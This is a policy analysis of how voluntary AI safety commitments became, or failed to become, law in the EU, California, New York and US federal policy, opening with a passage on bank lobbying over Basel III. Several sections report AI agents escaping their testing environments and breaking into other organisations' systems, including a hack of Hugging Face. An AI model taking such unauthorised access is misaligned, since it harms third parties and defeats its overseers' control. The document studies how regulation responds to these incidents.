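Lall also shows that the Committee loosened or postponed several other proposals after banks objected. For instance, it agreed not to make the new leverage ratio a binding minimum until at least 2018. But Basel III still raised the main capital requirement substantially. The rules moved away from the public interest only compared with the stricter ones the Committee could have written. Some Bank of England economists later argued for at least twice as much capital. That makes a reasonable case for weak capture, but it depends on accepting their estimate of the right level.

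Pablo Hernández de Cos, the Committee's chairman and head of Spain's central bank, said in early 2020 that delays in adopting the finished standards reflected "relentless lobbying" by banks that wanted adjustments (Roland, 2020, *Jurisdictions with biggest banks need to speed Basel III implementation*). He also blamed fading memories of the financial crisis and the belief that governments could serve other economic goals by rolling back reforms.

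Hernández de Cos was well placed to know how hard banks were pushing, though he also had an interest in defending his Committee's work. His complaint is good evidence that banks tried to change the rules, but it does not show how much of any country's delay they caused.

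## AI commitments that have become law in Europe, California and New York

AI companies made their first joint safety pledges in July 2023, and no law required anything similar of them until August 2025. During those two years, researchers could compare the companies' promises with their actions. The results were mixed, and companies did worst on some of the promises that are hardest for outsiders to check.

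### How well companies kept their pledges

The number of companies that signed the White House pledges of 2023 grew from seven to sixteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all sixteen on a rubric based on the commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

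A zero means that a company published no evidence that it had kept the promise, though it may still have kept it. Developers have good reason not to publish details of their security that could help thieves. According to the study, the design of the pledges was also to blame, because the White House set up no way to monitor them and the wording was often too vague for anyone to be sure what would satisfy it.

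The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The other twelve frameworks vary a lot in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores are partly natural in a field this young. But a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without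 inventing new practices.

Vague wording may matter more than the low scores. Stelling and colleagues found that a reader often can't predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The Seoul text also lets each company set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, so it can keep the promise by choosing thresholds its models are unlikely to cross.

These scores all depend on published documents, so they partly measure how well a company explains itself. Actual restraint is rarer and more informative. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, says this was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but that no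 authority could have compelled the decision and another company might have decided differently.

### Companies rewrite their own frameworks

Companies have also changed the commitments in their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks.

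Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, regardless of what competitors did. The third version dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Two months later the company still held back Mythos, so weakening a promise does not always make a company less cautious.

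Some revisions added protections. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Frameworks also need revising because the technology changes every few months. But the OpenAI and Anthropic revisions both made the companies' caution depend partly on their competitors. The free-rider argument for regulation predicts this dependence, which is better evidence for the argument than a low score on a rubric.

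### The European duties and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has applied to the developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It sorts models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. All providers of models above roughly 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in this class.

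These four duties resemble the contents of a frontier safety framework, but the Act describes them only in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Independent experts wrote it with advice from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

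In Europe, legislators created the duties first, and experts then used existing company practice to explain how to meet them. CSIS cites an Oxford comparison that found extensive overlap between the Code and the companies' own frameworks. CSIS attributes this to "coevolution", since many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on the American bills and the European Code at the same time. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a strict Californian bill and then chaired the Code's working group on reducing risks.

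Companies disliked parts of the Code. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, much as the Seoul signatories did. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, while Bengio said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

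Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the law.

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show, and the Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission's requests to companies for information suggest that the Code is also becoming the benchmark for those that did not sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, discusses these requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects providers to have signed the Code or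 to comply with its three chapters in another way. Drug companies can similarly depart from an ICH guideline if they are ready to defend the alternative.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have it tested, and order a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

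A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a request for information as well as for breaking the main rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a company to act, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then declare them binding. A promise could therefore become enforceable against one company in one case without a new law.

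The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests went to some of the most advanced developers. The Commission asked how these companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

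The requests followed serious incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

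In September a Commission spokesman told the providers to fix their problems and said that the Commission could if necessary "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

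The Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month. The Commission has used its power to ask questions and has threatened to use its other powers.

The companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. However, the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption makes sense for a model that stays in the laboratory, but is much harder to defend once the model has broken into someone else's computers. A court may have to decide which provision prevails.

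The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. Pour Demain also helped to organise an open letter to European leaders in November, which points out that the most demanding duties rely on what the companies declare about themselves. If the AI Office can't check those declarations, it has to rely on the companies' honesty.

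### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was much stricter than anything the companies had promised. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and on firms that rent out computing power. CSIS quotes experts who say even firm European supporters of AI safety would have thought it too burdensome. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

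Newsom's veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't have been the decisive objection, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, is even narrower. Its main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In May 2026 CSIS found public estimates above that compute threshold for only three models. The true number is probably higher, since developers rarely disclose how much compute they used.

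After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025. The following month Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, rewrote SB 53 around the report's idea of "trust, but verify". His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first well-known framework.

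The law takes its central device, the published framework, from the companies, and requires them to follow what they publish. It also adds several other duties:

- When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and says whether outside evaluators took part.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, before any customer has access to them.
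- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework.
- It must not punish certain employees who warn the authorities of a serious danger.

The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, or one six-hundredth of the maximum European fine. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could harm the company's reputation, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model.

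SB 53 leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to release a model whose risks exceed the developer's own thresholds. If a company's framework contains that promise, the state can enforce it, but only until the company publishes a new framework that drops it.

A company can also keep its bolder promises out of the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. This lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short. It also means California may be unable to enforce the document people usually discuss as the company's safety policy.

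### The first tests of the Californian law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

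The dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing a framework that a company writes itself. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's text means something other than what OpenAI says it meant. A bank can't argue that it meant something else by the capital rules, because it didn't write them.

The hack of Hugging Face was a more serious test of SB 53. Pho reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which for most purposes means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent can break out of its test environment and into another company's systems without meeting any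 of these criteria.

OpenAI did notify the EU of the same hack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. The Code of Practice asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. California therefore had no legal right to the report that European authorities received about a local company. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell how strictly the state will enforce it, but authorities can only investigate incidents they learn about.

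### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The legislature did so in 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 amendments |
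|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million to train, and some cheaper models derived from them | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |
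| Loss of control over a model | Not a separate risk | Included |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Most of the changes brought the law closer to SB 53, and the most important one removed the ban on release. Some made the law stricter by requiring developers to consider smaller disasters and the possibility of losing control of a model. Earlier drafts also required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither.

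The amendments also created an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and allowed it to write regulations. This could matter more than the lower fines, because New York now has an agency that can add at least some requirements without new legislation. California's legislature would have to pass another law to set a minimum standard for frameworks. How much New York's agency can add will depend on how broadly the courts read its powers and whether federal law displaces the state rules.

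### Where each duty stands

On the ladder of bindingness, the main provisions are far apart even when they cover the same subject.

| Provision | Place on the ladder | Who decides what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments | Public pledge | The companies, within a text agreed with governments |
| Company policy kept separate from the legal framework | Private policy | The company |
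| EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Statutory duty with penalties | Legislators in outline, the Commission in each case |
| EU Code of Practice | Official guidance that allows another method | Independent experts and the Commission |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework (California, New York) | Statutory duty with penalties | The company, under headings set by the state |
| Incident reporting (EU, California, New York) | Statutory duty with penalties | Legislators, with more detail from the Code in the EU |
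| Outside evaluation | Guidance in the EU, disclosure only in California and New York | The Code's authors in the EU, the company elsewhere |

Unlike drug laws, none of these provisions requires a licence or approval before a model is released. The EU can take a model off the market afterwards, but only once it has found a problem.

The duty to publish and follow a framework has become binding only in a limited sense, because the state enforces whatever the company wrote. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks, however, applies even if a company's own framework is poor. The Commission could still issue an order to a provider that never signed the Code and published a weak policy.

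### Why the modest bills passed

CSIS compared six US state bills with the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the strictest bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. The bills also grew more alike as they advanced. Legislators dropped the shutdown requirement after SB 1047, the ban on releasing dangerous models from the RAISE Act, and mandatory outside evaluation from both the RAISE Act and SB 53. CSIS suggests that once California had settled on a version companies could accept, other states had an obvious text to copy.

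The comparison covers only six bills. Only one was vetoed, and two had not passed when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, so the best evidence is what happened to particular provisions within the bills. Illinois is an important exception because its law, SB 315, requires developers to undergo outside evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as enacted, along with the laws of California and New York. A legislature can evidently pass a requirement for outside evaluation, at least after two other states have passed milder laws.

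One reading is that legislators have acted in a sensible order. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules and those that wait leave people exposed. On this reading, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the results and uses what it learns to write better rules. A detailed law from 2024 would also be out of date by now, since it could hardly have anticipated agents that break into other companies' systems.

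The other reading is that the industry wrote its own rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he argues that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. CSIS, which views the law more favorably, also attributes the loss of several provisions to industry opposition. If companies' own frameworks set the baseline, a law that copies it mostly burdens firms that had promised less.

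The first reading explains well why the states let companies write their own frameworks. It does not explain why California and New York gave up compulsory outside evaluation, because independent testing would produce the evidence that "trust but verify" is meant to gather. It also does not explain the narrow definition of a reportable incident, because a state that wants to learn about AI risks before a disaster should want to hear about near misses. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

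Industry influence explains the missing evaluations better. On the stricter test for capture, the public has a clear interest in independent checks, companies opposed them, and the final texts moved away from them. But nobody has shown how much that opposition changed legislators' votes, and some legislators may have doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators. The case for weak capture is reasonable for this provision but much less convincing for the laws as a whole, because they gave the public new reports and legal remedies.

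People also move between the groups involved, which makes it harder to separate influence from honest agreement. One author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

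## The unsettled federal rules in the United States

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding American rules still came from a few states. The federal government mostly asked companies to cooperate. But in June the Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer the same night.

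### The order against state laws

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. The order does not overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft explains in its note *Executive Order 14365*. A president can direct federal agencies, but federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption, only through an act of Congress or a valid rule made under one. Trump therefore told agencies to challenge certain state AI laws, attach conditions to federal funding and propose a preemption bill.

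The states with frontier AI laws continued to regulate. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 instead of repealing it, and Illinois enacted a law requiring outside evaluation. The threat to funding may have discouraged other states, but developers still had to obey the laws already in force.

### Early access by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the same danger, warning that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and run complex operations with little human help.

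Trump planned to sign an order on such models on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

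*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design an arrangement with developers for examining their AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it, and help choose the trusted partners who get it next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

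The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. Reports often describe them as a period before public release, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) does the same. If a developer plans to give trusted partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August, and the public might not get it until October.

A developer can also refuse to take part. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order's tests cover only cyberattacks, while company frameworks usually cover biological weapons too.

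The cut from 90 days to 30 clearly moved the policy towards what industry wanted. It is weaker evidence of regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that officials need more than a month to test a model, and a company could have refused the longer period as easily as the shorter one.

### Two models withdrawn overnight

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, two models it had recently released. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

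Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the models were offline by that night.

Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown suggest that Commerce acted because an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions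 of people" over such a narrow finding.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. But even if the danger was real, other developers could not know what would lead Commerce to restrict their models. Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House raised this point in a letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

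On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The article called the June order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), 18 days after imposing them.

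Also on 26 June, another developer, apparently OpenAI, said that at the government's request it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the models could do and given it the partners' names. Axios reports that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable. The company may have had its own reasons to be cautious, but by then it also knew that Commerce could take a rival's models off the market in an evening, so refusing may have looked risky.

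### The power behind the letter

The letter relied on two existing provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the United States Code (as published by FindLaw) lets Commerce impose temporary controls by telling a particular company that it needs an export licence.

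The other provision is a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. Under section 744.22(b), the bureau can tell an individual company that it needs a licence because an item might end up serving military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The bureau reviews applications for these licences with a "presumption of denial", so a company that receives a notice can't expect to get a licence simply by applying.

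Commerce had already sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Using one to restrict access to an AI model was new, and it required neither a new statute nor a public consultation.

The order of 2 June did not prevent Commerce from restricting Anthropic's models. The provision against compulsory licensing limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models, and doesn't affect Commerce's other powers. The administration could therefore ask every developer for early access while ordering Anthropic to restrict models it had already released. Early access stayed voluntary partly because Trump had just rejected a broader version of the order. The export law let Commerce act against Anthropic without the administration having to settle its general policy.

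The power was a poor fit for the purpose, however. Its critics have three main objections.

- The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The letter covered every foreigner, whatever their nationality or purpose.
- The statute applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and a period for public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.
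- Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its control if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau that authority, which suggests that its supporters think the bureau lacks it.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, discusses the third objection. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from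 the program to something like its source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export.

These objections are strong, but Anthropic complied at once, before they could help it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. An authority can bind a company even when its legal power to do so is doubtful, if defying the order is dangerous and the order ends before a judge can rule.

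The order was binding, but it enforced neither Anthropic's own framework nor any shared standard, so it did not turn a voluntary commitment into law. It was similar to a drug regulator rejecting a medicine without ever having explained what evidence it wanted. Mayer Brown describes a more orderly use of the same export rules, in which Commerce would publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern so that developers could test for them before release.

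### A framework finished in private

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework for early access and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government has not published the text.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The June order made the cyber tests classified, and a detailed list of what they measure could help an attacker. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing how long the government keeps a model, what companies promise or what happens when a model does badly.

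An unpublished framework is weaker than a public pledge. Customers can't complain that a company misled them with a promise they never saw. Researchers can't check the companies' conduct against the text, as they did with the White House commitments of 2023. Legislators who wanted to make the arrangement compulsory would first need to see it, whereas the company frameworks that California's legislators drew on were public.

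### The summer's incidents

Over the summer, companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Existing federal powers were of limited use against such incidents. In his June order, Trump had told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But the main federal hacking offences require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose test goes wrong may not have intended any break-in. Export controls restrict who can use a model, so they would not stop an American company from running a careless test in the United States.

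McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by mid-September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly. The same week, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

The main House draft appeared on 4 June, before the disclosures, so the incidents did not start this work. News of serious Senate talks came after the disclosures, but Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. The incidents most likely made an existing project more urgent, but nobody can call them a trigger until a law passes.

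### What the bills would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which came out of the same project. Senate leaders have negotiated a separate proposal.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Senate talks, as reported in September |
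|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
| Developers covered | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Those with the most advanced models |
| Who checks | Auditors, twice a year | Private verifiers with a federal licence, for the very largest developers | In dispute |

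The June draft stayed close to the state laws, with the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophe. Developers would have to explain how they protect unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage risks from models used inside the company. The fines were much higher, up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation. The twice-yearly audits would apply to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

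In California, a developer has to follow its own framework but can rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act, a new federal bill, would go further by directing an under secretary of commerce for AI security to set minimum requirements for every framework, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The under secretary could also adjust the compute threshold as the technology changes, and would evaluate the incident reports developers must file.

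The bill would give Commerce permanent power to write safety standards. Commerce sent Anthropic the letter in June, but under the bill it would have to make rules that apply to all the developers concerned. The largest developers would have to hire their own verifiers, so a verifier might be lenient with a client it wanted to keep. Verifiers would need a federal licence, which should limit that temptation if Commerce is willing to take licences away.

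The main parts of the reported Senate plan are a duty of care and a power for the government to block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge such a decision in federal court. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, is negotiating with Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others familiar with the talks. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

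A duty of care is a broad principle, so developers cannot be sure what would satisfy it. Government testing would help define what the duty requires, which may be why the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies chose their own tests, they would largely decide what evidence the government had when it considered blocking a release.

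A power to block a model's release would be weaker than the approval system for medicines, because under the reported terms a developer could release a model unless the government stopped it. It would still go much further than any of the state laws, because it would not depend on what the developer had promised.

### One national rule

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use the models. Trahan's office said California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general would then enforce the federal standards instead of their own states' laws. The Senate negotiators also want to override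 state AI laws.

The National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry trade group, has asked for something like this. Its *Response to WH Executive Order* called on Congress to pass "one clear federal standard" and end the "conflicting patchwork" of state laws. For frontier safety, the complaint about a patchwork is weaker than it sounds, because the laws of California and New York cover almost the same developers and impose very similar duties. A company that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the other. Preemption would help companies more by protecting them from stricter laws that states might pass later.

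The June order gave developers another reason to want a federal statute. In its statement about the withdrawal, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The second developer wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". Neither statement endorses a particular bill, but a company that has seen Commerce act without warning might accept stricter duties in exchange for written criteria and a right of appeal.

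Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI safety rules, began advertising in Massachusetts against Trahan's preemption plans the week the draft appeared. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. He argued that state legislators had protected the public from new technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of the six members who released it were Democrats.

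Carson's argument applies to the summer's incidents. California's law did not require OpenAI to report that its agent had hacked Hugging Face. The state could fix this by widening its definition of a reportable incident, but under the June draft it would probably have had to wait three years. A federal law with a good definition would fix the problem for the whole country at once. It is therefore reasonable to accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard, but not for one that merely repeats what the states already require.

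### The new Congress

In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result will not end the patchwork of state laws, but says it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Like any other bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January, when the new members take their seats. Its supporters can reintroduce it, but Democratic chairs will then decide which bills the committees consider. Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer set the Senate's timetable, so the Republican negotiators have a few weeks left to use those positions.

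The change probably means the industry will have to concede more to get preemption. If Congress does nothing, the state laws remain, which suits Democrats who rejected the June draft better than companies that want one rule. Democrats can therefore ask for stronger federal duties in return for preemption. They can't dictate the terms, however, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Trump can veto whatever passes.

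Oversight could change sooner, because it does not need the president's signature. Committee chairs can demand documents and call officials to testify, so Democratic chairs could ask for the unpublished framework and the evidence behind the June letter. But a hearing would not take away Commerce's claimed power to send another letter.

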